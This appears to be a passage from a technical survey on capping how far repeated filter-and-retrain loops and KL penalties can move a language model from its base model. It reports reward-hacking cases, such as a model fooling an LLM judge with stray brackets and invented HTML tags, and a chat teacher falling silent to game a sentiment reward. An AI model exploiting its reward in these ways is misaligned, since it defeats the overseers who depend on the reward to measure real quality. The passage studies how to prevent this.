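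Sessa and colleagues see not having to choose N in advance as an advantage of the repeated loop. For a designer who wants to limit how far training changes the model, this is a drawback, because the loop lacks the built-in limit of a direct best-of-16 run. If the loop keeps running, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs, as in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove that repeated best-of-n converges for any n of at least 2, to the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to give the higher-scoring response. The choice of n affects only the speed of convergence, unless the designer also mixes the original model back in.

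True quality may peak long before that, as it did in the best-of-N tests by Huang, Block and colleagues. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this as a common pattern. Five rounds of a best-of-4 loop correspond to N = 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. If quality peaks at N = 100, the fourth round takes the loop from too little selection (N = 64) to too much (N = 256).

Repetition has a second possible benefit, which the exact calculation leaves out. Training on one prompt can improve a model's answers to others, so a later round may find good outputs where the base model found none. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested this on competition mathematics with a loop they call ReST-EM. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% accuracy on the test problems, while the ordinary loop reached 41% in its second round and 41.9% in its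 third. Their filter was a pass/fail check for the right answer, so later rounds would add nothing if the model were trained exactly on each problem separately. The extra accuracy probably comes from learning that carries over between problems, but the difference is small and they did not repeat the runs to measure the noise.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) provides clearer evidence of this carry-over. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on logic puzzles involving two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. Three rounds of preference training on the model's own judgements raised overall accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%. One round with correct labels did slightly better, at 46.6%, and adding a round with correct labels after self-training gave about 53%. A better filter therefore improved accuracy more than two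 additional rounds did. It also uses less of the budget, because each unit of selection achieves more.

The cap is also weaker because training on some prompts changes the model's outputs on others. The factor of (1/q)ᵀ applies only to prompts on which the loop filtered outputs. On other prompts, the model changes through generalization alone, and no bound limits how likely a harmful output can become.

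### What counts as a round

Developers don't always use "round" to mean another generation of selection. *AuXSpec* (2026), which turns program descriptions into formal specifications, lists three rounds of expert iteration (another name for a filter-and-retrain loop). The first two rounds sample from the same model on different problem sets. Only the third samples from a model trained on the accepted results from the first two, so a problem can have gone through at most two successive selections.

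The acceptance rates in that project can't serve as q either. Its filter accepted 43%, 33% and 45% of attempts in the three rounds, but these rates pool all the problems, and one over the acceptance rate is much larger for a hard problem. An attempt can also include up to 8 repairs, or 16 in the last round, and the developers rewrote some repaired answers as first attempts. Training on those teaches the model to give in one step an answer it had reached only after several corrections. The base model might almost never have given that answer directly, so training could raise its probability by a factor far larger than one over the acceptance rate.

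A loop that looks like standard best-of-4 can exceed its factor in the same way. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to shorten mathematical proofs. In each round, the model writes four simplifications of every proof, and the loop keeps the shortest correct one only if it is at least 20% shorter than the original. If one simplification in 1,000 qualifies, training on the kept examples can make such simplifications about 1,000 times likelier, even though each round draws only four samples per proof. Later rounds also pair the original proofs with the results of several successive simplifications. The Kᵀ rule doesn't cover those results because they weren't sampled directly from the original proof.

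Loops that train a model on its own correct reasoning also differ in where each round's training starts. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes loops that retrain the base model on each round's new data from those that continue from the previous round's weights. If training exactly reproduces the distribution of the kept outputs, the choice makes no difference, because those outputs come from the latest model in both cases. Restarting from the base weights therefore does not reset the round count.

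Restarting from the base model each round can still help when training is inexact. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's model on programming problems. Both did about equally well on the problems' own test set, but restarting did much better on a separate programming benchmark. Roe and colleagues found that most trait amplification disappeared with restarts, which also suggests that restarting helps. Neither result shows how many more rounds a designer could allow.

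The designer has to sample from the base model again to reset the count. Each new model is then one selection away from p₀, with a factor of 1/q, however many came before it. If the reward is unchanged, this only repeats the first round. Resetting is useful when the designer has learned something from the previous model, such as a flaw in the reward, and wants to select again without building on the outputs that exploited that flaw.

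The count also has to include other training stages. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language model that went through four rounds of rejection sampling, with a reinforcement learning run between rounds. Each round collected correct answers from the latest reinforcement-learned model to train a better starting point for the next run. Counting only the four filtering factors would leave out everything the reinforcement learning changed. Likewise, a team that starts a new loop from a model another team has already filtered can use only what remains of M if it wants to keep the original guarantee.

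Finite samples add a different kind of error. The cap limits only the average over all possible runs, so the model the company releases may still come from an unlucky run, like the example in the first section.

### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how overoptimization develops when developers repeatedly collect feedback, fit a reward model and train against it. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with simulated human feedback. The model being trained had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and was the measure of true quality.

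Wolf and colleagues ran four iterations of every method. In each iteration, the latest model generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. They trained a new proxy on these labels, then ran 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, against it. They tested the models on 2,000 unseen instructions. Most settings had eight random seeds, but one had four because of limited computing power.

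In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, models restarted from the original still had positive gold scores at such distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each iteration, but the improvement levelled off after three, and some overoptimization remained after four in every setting. Training the reward model on all the preference labels collected so far helped more than using only the newest labels or a sample from all iterations.

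They also compared three ways of starting each iteration:

- **From the original model.** Training begins again from the supervised fine-tuned model that started the loop. This was the most robust choice, although it gives up whatever useful training the previous iteration had done.
- **From an interpolation.** The new starting weights lie between the previous iteration's starting weights and its final weights. Average results improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the method could not rescue runs that had overoptimized severely.
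- **From the last model.** Training continues where the previous iteration ended. These runs overoptimized again in the second iteration, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

Runs that restarted from the original model, with preference data combined in the same way, improved in every iteration, so the last failure did not come from a lack of new information. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to falling entropy, meaning that the model's outputs had become too uniform for further optimization to do much. The problem is worse in an exact filter-and-retrain loop. Once a filter has removed an output, the next model gives it probability zero, and no later round can bring it back, even if the designer has since corrected the reward.

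The results transfer only partly to filter-and-retrain loops, partly because a PPO iteration can move the model much further than a round of filtering. A top-10% filter adds 2.3 nats under exact training, so it would take about 87 rounds to cover the 200 nats that a PPO run can cover in a single iteration. A cap of three PPO iterations is therefore no guide to M unless something else limits the movement within each iteration.

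The other difference is the new reward model. Fresh labels on the latest outputs can train the proxy to penalize an exploit that emerged in the previous iteration. A loop with a fixed reward gets no such correction and will keep rewarding the exploit. The plateau after three iterations is therefore no reason to expect that three rounds of ordinary filtering are safe or that a fourth would be harmful. The comparison of starting points is more useful, but "from the original model" meant that PPO began by sampling from the original model. The nearest equivalent in a filtering loop is to draw new samples from the base model, which differs from ReST-EM's method of restarting the weights and training them on the latest model's outputs.

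### How quickly gains fade

Results from filter-and-retrain loops vary too much to suggest a single recommended number of rounds. In the 2023 ReST-EM experiments, Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones for each. Test accuracy in mathematics rose only a little after the first round. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round and accuracy fell in the second. Performance on the training problems kept rising in both subjects, so Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, which would have been worse in programming because it had only about a third as many problems.

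Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a filter could still contribute in each round. They had a model judge its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than its answers overall. This gap shrank nearly to zero in two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. On the 7-billion model, they also tried a filter that ranked answers by the model's confidence and kept a fixed share, and the gap was almost gone after one round. Each further round with such a filter would have used more of M for almost no gain in accuracy.

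They also found that the later models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts but fewer when allowed many. They suggested that a model may fail to recognise rare correct answers and so filter them out. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found the same reversal with a checker that makes no mistakes, so faulty judging can't be the only cause. In that study, models wrote small programs that transform text, given examples of the result. After two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 53.0% of the easier tasks within 8 attempts, up from 46.0%. Within 64 attempts it solved 61.5%, while the original model solved 68.0%. The original model also solved more at 64 attempts on the harder tasks, and in all four training runs.

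Repeated filtering can therefore make a model lose some of its rare good outputs while its usual performance improves. This doesn't always happen. The model that Singh and colleagues trained with ReST-EM outperformed the original model at every number of attempts they tested. They used a larger model and different tasks, and no experiment shows which difference matters.

Strozzi also reports how much each round added to the share of tasks solved within 8 attempts, averaged over the four runs. The table shows these gains next to those of *OProver* (2026), a system that writes formal mathematical proofs and checks them with a compiler. The *OProver* figures are for proofs found within 32 attempts.

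| Loop | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 7.2 points | 1.9 points | – |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 5.1 points | 2.8 points | – |
| *OProver*, 8 billion parameters | 6.7 points | 0.8 points | 4.8 points |
| *OProver*, 32 billion parameters | 3.4 points | 5.2 points | – |

Most other recent loops are more like those in the top half of the table. *OptProver* (2026), also a theorem prover, gained most in its first round and less in each later one. An 11-billion-parameter model for judging images and text, in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), improved by about 10% on average in the first of four rounds and about 3% in each of the others. *B-STaR* (2024) reports that self-taught models often stop improving after only a few iterations. But the *Seed1.5-VL* developers saw consistent improvement over four rounds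 and expected more from further ones. They collected additional difficult prompts each round, which gave the model new problems to learn from in later rounds.

### A fixed cap and a stopping rule

Capping the number of rounds with the formula and stopping when gains fade can lead to the same number of rounds, but they protect against different things. The cap depends on M and q, and M depends on how often the base model does harm. The stopping rule depends on measured performance, so the loop continues while performance keeps rising, even though performance can look the same whether a rare harm has become ten or a thousand times more likely.

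Fading gains are also an unreliable sign that performance has peaked. The smaller *OProver* model gained only 0.8 points in one round, but a rule that stopped training there would have missed the 4.8 points that followed. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a loop for rewriting formal proofs, one measure of proof quality peaked after the second round and two others after the third, and later rounds were flat or worse. No single round was best for every measure, so the developers chose a separate checkpoint for each.

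Some developers respond to a plateau by training more. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) describes a loop that checks after each stage whether performance has stopped improving. If it has, the system regenerates its training data, filters them more aggressively, retrains from a base checkpoint and continues. This may work well for building a stronger prover, since a proof checker can reliably check each step. If the reward were flawed, however, the same procedure would continue training past the plateau, the one thing that might have ended the loop. If the latest model generates the new data, the new cycle also adds to the earlier round count, even though the weights are reset to the base checkpoint.

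A designer can combine the two rules by treating the cap as a maximum. With M = 1,000 and a top-10% filter, the loop runs for at most three rounds. If held-out evaluations show no benefit after the second round, the designer releases an earlier model and leaves at least a factor of 10 unused. The loop stops after the third round even if that round brings a large gain. A fourth round would require a base model with a lower rate of harm, a larger clean sample showing that the current base model's rate is already low enough, or a decision to accept more risk.

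## Penalizing distance from the original model

A cap on rounds limits how far the model moves by limiting how often the loop runs, whereas a KL penalty discourages the movement directly. The designer subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the model diverges from the base model, p₀, so a further step away from p₀ is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Eventually no step does, and the model stops moving however long the loop runs. How close to p₀ it stops depends on the strength of the penalty, the range of the reward and where in the loop the designer applies the penalty.

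### The best model under the penalty

With a penalty of strength β, the aim is the model π that maximizes

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ p₀)

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, each nat of divergence costs a tenth of the full range. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the well-known solution, which in this notation is

π\*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

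To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π\*:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ p₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

The ratio bound follows in one step. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Z is an average of e^(r/β) under the base model, so it is at least e^(r/β) at the lowest reward. No output's probability can therefore rise by a factor of more than

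M = e^(R/β)

This formula does not include the number of rounds. At the penalized optimum, an output's reward limits how much more likely it can become, whereas a cap on KL alone would let the model use all the allowed divergence to make one rare event more likely. The table shows the limit for R = 1. The last column assumes the worst case, in which the proxy gives 1 to a harmful output with a base probability of one in a million and 0 to everything else.

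| β | Largest possible ratio | Probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7 in a million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.8% |

Halving β squares the limit, so a penalty that looks only slightly weaker can remove the whole guarantee. Staying within a chosen M requires a β of at least R/ln M. For R = 1, the minimum β is 0.43 at M = 10 and 0.14 at M = 1,000.

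The limit is often far above the true ratio. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least e^(r̄/β), where r̄ is the base model's average reward, so the gap between the highest possible reward and r̄ can replace R. Suppose the base model's rewards on a prompt are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, this change lowers the limit from 22,000 to 148, while calculating Z directly shows that the largest ratio is 10. The gap has to be measured for each prompt, because nearly all base outputs may score close to zero on a hard prompt.

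The penalty also yields less reward than a quantilizer with the same largest ratio. In the evenly spread example, a top-10% quantilizer has an average reward of 0.95. The penalized optimum averages 0.90, because it raises probabilities gradually with reward, while the quantilizer raises everything above its threshold by the largest ratio. A designer who doesn't know how the rewards are spread, and relies on the bound e^(R/β), has to set β to 0.43 and gets an average of only 0.68.

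Some training systems adjust β automatically to keep the measured KL near a target. The ratio bound then depends on the lowest value β reaches, so a designer who wants the bound has to set a minimum β.

### Putting the penalty into the score

A filter-and-retrain loop doesn't maximize the penalized objective directly, so the penalty has to enter somewhere. Dong and colleagues put it in the score. Their optional variant of RAFT replaces r(x) with

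r(x) − β · ln(pₜ(x)/p₀(x))

and ranks the samples by the result. Outputs that have already become likelier than they were under the base model lose points, and outputs that have become rarer gain them.

This works cleanly if selection is soft, meaning that the loop keeps an output with probability proportional to e raised to its score. Write ℓₜ(x) for the log ratio ln(pₜ(x)/p₀(x)). One round of exact training gives

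ℓₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − β) · ℓₜ(x) + r(x) + constant

where the constant is the same for every output and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log ratio starts at zero. After t rounds it is r(x) multiplied by (1 − (1 − β)ᵗ)/β, plus a constant, and for β between 0 and 1 the multiplier climbs towards 1/β. The loop therefore settles at the optimum π\*. Without a penalty the multiplier is simply t, so a loop with β = 0.1 never goes beyond what ten unpenalized rounds would do.

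| Rounds | Ratio limit without a penalty (R = 1) | Ratio limit with β = 0.1 (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 148 | 60 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 674 |
| 20 | 490 million | 6,500 |
| No limit on rounds | None | 22,000 |

The bound holds even if the reward changes between rounds. Each round multiplies the influence of all earlier rewards by 1 − β, so if every reward has a range of at most R, their combined effect on the log ratio has a range of at most R/β. The influence of a flawed reward also fades after the designer replaces it. At β = 0.1, less than half of that influence remains after seven rounds.

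A stronger penalty isn't always safer. Above β = 1 the loop overshoots its resting point, and above β = 2 it swings back and forth by growing amounts. Smaller selection steps prevent this. The update in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) has the same form, with an explicit step size η and penalty weight α. It raises the current model to the power 1 − ηα and the reference model to the power ηα, then multiplies by the exponential of η times the estimated value. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a similar mixture where the score is a preference between two models' responses, and proves that the latest model converges to the penalized equilibrium. Some older methods guarantee convergence only for an average over all the models produced during training.

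This argument fails for hard filters. Suppose a top-10% filter has run for one round under exact training. Every surviving output is ten times as likely as it was under the base model, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from each and the ranking doesn't change. The penalty would give the dropped outputs a huge bonus for having become rare, but the model never produces them, so the bonus is never applied. In this idealized case the penalty does nothing, and the bound after T rounds is still (1/q)ᵀ.

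Picking the best of K samples is less extreme, because weaker outputs sometimes win and so stay in the model. The loop would stay at the penalized optimum if it landed there, since all outputs have equal scores at that point. But a ranking treats tiny and large score differences alike, so the loop keeps overshooting. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and the optimum gives the better one 60% of the time. With the best of two samples, the filter favours the better answer whenever its probability is below 60% and the other answer whenever it is above. The probability goes from 50% to 75%, then to 56%, 81%, 65% and 43%, and never settles.

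Real training is inexact, so the penalty can still have an effect. Dong and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 0.1 on a 7-billion-parameter model, picking the best of 8 samples. Stronger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point in KL. The average reward rose from 0.77 before the loop to 2.14 with no penalty and 2.03 with the strongest, so the strongest penalty reduced the gain by about 8%.

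*Back to Basics* (2024) tested stronger penalties on the same kind of loop, with two samples per prompt. It compared RAFT with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on all the samples, weighting each by how its score compares with the others. At β = 0.1, both ended up equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model. The paper attributes this to RAFT training only on the top-ranked sample, because a large penalty changes which sample ranks first. A designer who wants the bound e^(R/β) therefore needs to replace the ranking with soft selection or put the penalty somewhere else.

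### Putting the penalty into the training loss

The second option is to leave the filter alone and change the fine-tuning step. Let f be the distribution of the outputs that the filter kept. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the average of ln π(x) over f, and the anchored version maximizes

Σ f(x) · ln π(x) − β · KL(π ‖ p₀)

The condition for a maximum, with constants collected on the right, is

f(x)/π(x) − β · ln(π(x)/p₀(x)) = the same constant for every x

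Suppose the filter keeps the top share q and the loop has come to rest, so that the new model equals the old one. On the kept outputs f(x)/π(x) is 1/q, and on the discarded ones it is zero. If w₁ is the ratio to the base model on the kept outputs and w₀ the ratio on the discarded ones, the condition becomes

1/q − β · ln w₁ = −β · ln w₀, so w₁ = w₀ · e^(1/(qβ))

The kept outputs have probability q under the current model, and therefore q/w₁ under the base model. The discarded ones have probability (1 − q)/w₀ under the base model. These add up to 1, which gives

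w₁ = q + (1 − q) · e^(1/(qβ))

For example, with q = 0.1 and β = 4.17, the exponential is 11 and the ratio is 0.1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10. If training starts from the base model, the largest ratio is 2.4 after one round, 3.8 after two, 5.2 after three and 6.4 after four, and it approaches 10 without passing it.

The reward's range has dropped out, because the filter uses only the ranking. A designer can therefore have a ratio bound even when the reward has no known maximum. But β now has a different scale, and values that are common in reinforcement learning give no protection. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives about e¹⁰⁰. The stricter the filter, the stronger the penalty has to be:

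| Kept share | β for M = 10 | β for M = 100 | β for M = 1,000 | Average reward at M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.17 | 2.12 | 1.43 | 0.545 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.725 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.905 |

The last column again assumes base rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Combining a strict filter with a strong anchor is a poor choice. With a 10% filter, the loop settles on a model that puts a tenth of its probability on the top 1% of base outputs and spreads the rest over all the others, so the average reward hardly rises. A filter that discards only the worst 10% in each round gets close to the quantilizer's 0.95 at the same M, though it takes many more rounds.

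Unlike a plain hard filter, this loop never removes an output completely. The discarded outputs keep the positive ratio w₀, so a later round with a corrected reward can still bring them back.

### Reversing the direction of the penalty

The penalties so far use reverse KL, which averages the log ratio over the trained model's outputs. Forward KL, KL(p₀ ‖ π), averages over the base model's outputs. The only term in it that depends on π is −Σ p₀(x) · ln π(x), which is the ordinary training loss on samples from the base model. Adding forward KL to the fine-tuning loss with weight β is therefore the same as mixing base samples into the training data with a replay share of α = β/(1 + β). For example, a weight of 1 gives a half-and-half mixture. The ratio bound for replayed data, derived in a later section, applies here too.

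The two directions protect against different things, as becomes clear when forward KL replaces reverse KL in the reward objective. *Theoretical Analysis* gives the optimum in this case as well, which in the notation used here is

π(x) = β · p₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every output keeps at least a share 1/(1 + R/β) of its original probability, so the model can't forget what the base model used to do. The ratio in the other direction has no such limit when β is below R. Take β = 0.5 and the harmful output from the first table, which has a base probability of one in a million and the only reward of 1. The reverse penalty holds it to 7 in a million. The forward penalty lets it take up about half of all outputs. Forward KL is a reasonable tool for preserving variety, but a designer worried about rare exploits needs the reverse direction or a much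 larger β.

### When the reward has no ceiling

The bound e^(R/β) weakens as R grows, and learned reward models usually give unbounded scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how badly the KL penalty can fail in that case. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Their first theorem shows that if the reward under the base model is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any chosen reward level and any KL divergence above zero, some other distribution has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence from the base model.

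The construction moves a little probability to outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so its chance of exceeding 1,000 is one in a billion. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above 100,000 to one in 10,000 also adds at least about 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. If the base model's chance of a reward above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, each of these changes would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

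No penalty strength fixes this, because when the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(r/β) is infinite for every β, so neither Z nor the optimum π\* exists. Kwa and colleagues show that the construction carries over to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If true utility is light-tailed, the constructed models can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true utility ends up no higher than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also note that many other models score highly, and that the training dynamics determine which one training reaches.

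A second pair of theorems covers filtering, where a selector keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to the base model's level, because the selected outputs are then those with the largest errors. A strict quantilizer would have the same problem, although its ratio bound would still hold.

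The results are more encouraging when errors are light-tailed, since a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in proxy reward. If error and utility are independent and utility has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. A similar result holds for raising the selection threshold when the error's tail falls off fast enough. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true utility but occurs only in outputs whose true utility is within one standard deviation of the mean. Very strict selection then picks the outputs in this range with large positive errors, so true utility can't rise more than one standard deviation above the mean.

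To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences with exceptionally high Starling scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

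The remedy is to bound the reward of each output before training. Squashing the average reward over all outputs isn't enough, because a few enormous scores can still bring that average close to its maximum while the model otherwise behaves like the base model. Bounding has a drawback when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its designers clipped its profits.

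Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of bounding a learned reward. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the model it started from. With the raw reward, the trained model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, fell to 0.1%. The best method, which reached 70.8%, subtracted the reward of a reference answer and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. Rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards seen so far gave 67.0%. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0%. The clipping limits moved with the rewards, so they set no fixed ceiling.

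A sigmoid sets R to 1, but the designer still has to choose β with the ratio in mind. Fu and colleagues found less reward hacking when they raised β from 0.01 to 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, these values limit the ratio to e¹⁰⁰ and about 22,000. The first limit is too large to matter in practice, so bounding the reward can improve average quality considerably without guaranteeing anything about rare outputs.

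### When the base model is only an imitation

The penalty measures distance from p₀, which is usually a model trained to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a trained model can be close to p₀ without being close to the people. A good predictor can't be certain about situations it hasn't seen, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. Training for reward can then amplify that probability. The trained model's KL divergence from the people can be infinite even if p₀ is very close to the people in one direction of KL and the trained model is very close to p₀.

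Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The hypothesis "the person behaves as before until some new event happens, and maximizes reward from then on" fits the past exactly as well as the same hypothesis without the switch, and its program is only slightly longer. If the switch adds 20 bits, the predictor gives it at least about a millionth of the weight of the hypothesis without the switch. A trained model can therefore maximize reward after the event while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays at about 14 nats over its whole lifetime. More training data barely helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened.

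Cohen and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real model. They had Mixtral, an open language model, play both a teacher and a student in a chat, and trained the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A fixed penalty per token was either too weak to matter once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy, or so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They instead built a hard limit into the model, a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

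With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget at the start, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, it moved in the same direction but less successfully. A language model used as a judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89%. If the trained model were within 10 nats of human behaviour, the teacher would keep replying with silence in at least roughly one in 22,000 human conversations of this kind. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this happens even that often.

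The bound e^(R/β) is relative to the base model, so it doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour. The hard case is a new situation where nobody has measured the base model's rate of harm and the base model's predictions are uncertain.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people gives it, and the leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the anchor never overstates how likely the trusted people are to do something, so any ratio or KL limit relative to the anchor also holds relative to those people. No one yet knows how to compute this anchor at scale, and if the plausible models disagree too often, it would mostly ask for help.

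A designer could approximate the idea by penalizing divergence from several reference models at once. *Theoretical Analysis* shows that this is equivalent to penalizing divergence from a single anchor, the weighted geometric mean of the references, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. If any reference model gives an output zero probability, so does the anchor. An output with a low but nonzero probability under one reference loses some probability, though less than it would if the anchor used the lowest reference probability. The ratio bound then holds relative to the combined anchor, so the designer has to measure the base rate of harm under that anchor.

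### What the penalty does for true quality

A penalty could satisfy the ratio bound and still do little to produce a good model, as early evidence suggested. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with PPO at several penalty strengths, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of true reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run level off earlier on that curve. Gao and colleagues compared this effect to early stopping and set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

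Stopping earlier on the curve can matter a lot when nobody is monitoring the true reward. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the KL penalty prevented a large drop in the true reward.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Small Qwen models were trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model, given the correct solution, judged each answer. Without regularization, the trained model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on the test problems, including runs in which a simple rule checked the answer.

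| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Gradient regularization is their alternative to the anchor. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the expected reward changes when the weights change slightly. They reason that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward, where the reward is less accurate, so training should prefer flat regions. They acknowledge that the method could favour an exploit that is flat. It also doesn't limit the distance from the base model, so a designer who replaces the anchor with it loses the ratio bound.

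The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from single runs, while the smaller model had three seeds per method. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either method for these tests. The KL penalty had β = 0.05, and the reward gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for formatting, so R = 5 and the guaranteed ratio is again e¹⁰⁰. The anchor's benefit on the judged problems therefore came from its effect on the course of training, and it doesn't show how common a rare exploit might become.

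These results are consistent with the comparison with early stopping. In the unregularized run that Ackermann and colleagues plot, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping at the peak would have avoided much of the damage. Their separate experiment on general instruction following is more informative, because they stopped every run early. They used a learned reward model and tuned the strength of each regularizer. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons with reference answers without a penalty and 52.8% with the KL penalty. The two smaller models also did better with the penalty, so in that setting it did more than end training sooner.

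The penalty is harder to justify on performance alone when the reward is reliable. With the rule-based check, it made almost no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by about 8 points. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with this kind of reward has generally dropped the penalty, citing the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, although Kimi K2 kept it. In a filter-and-retrain loop with a dependable pass/fail check, dropping the penalty leaves only the limit set by the base model's pass rate. On a prompt the base model almost never solves, a designer who needs a small M still has to anchor the model or stop selecting.

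## Deciding whether the reference model may be updated

The ratio bound e^(R/β) holds only while the penalty measures distance from the base model. Many developers occasionally replace the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, which resets the penalty to zero and lets the model move again. These reference resets often improve measured performance, but each one multiplies the ratio bound. A designer who wants a mild loop has to decide how many to allow, if any.

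### Why developers reset the reference

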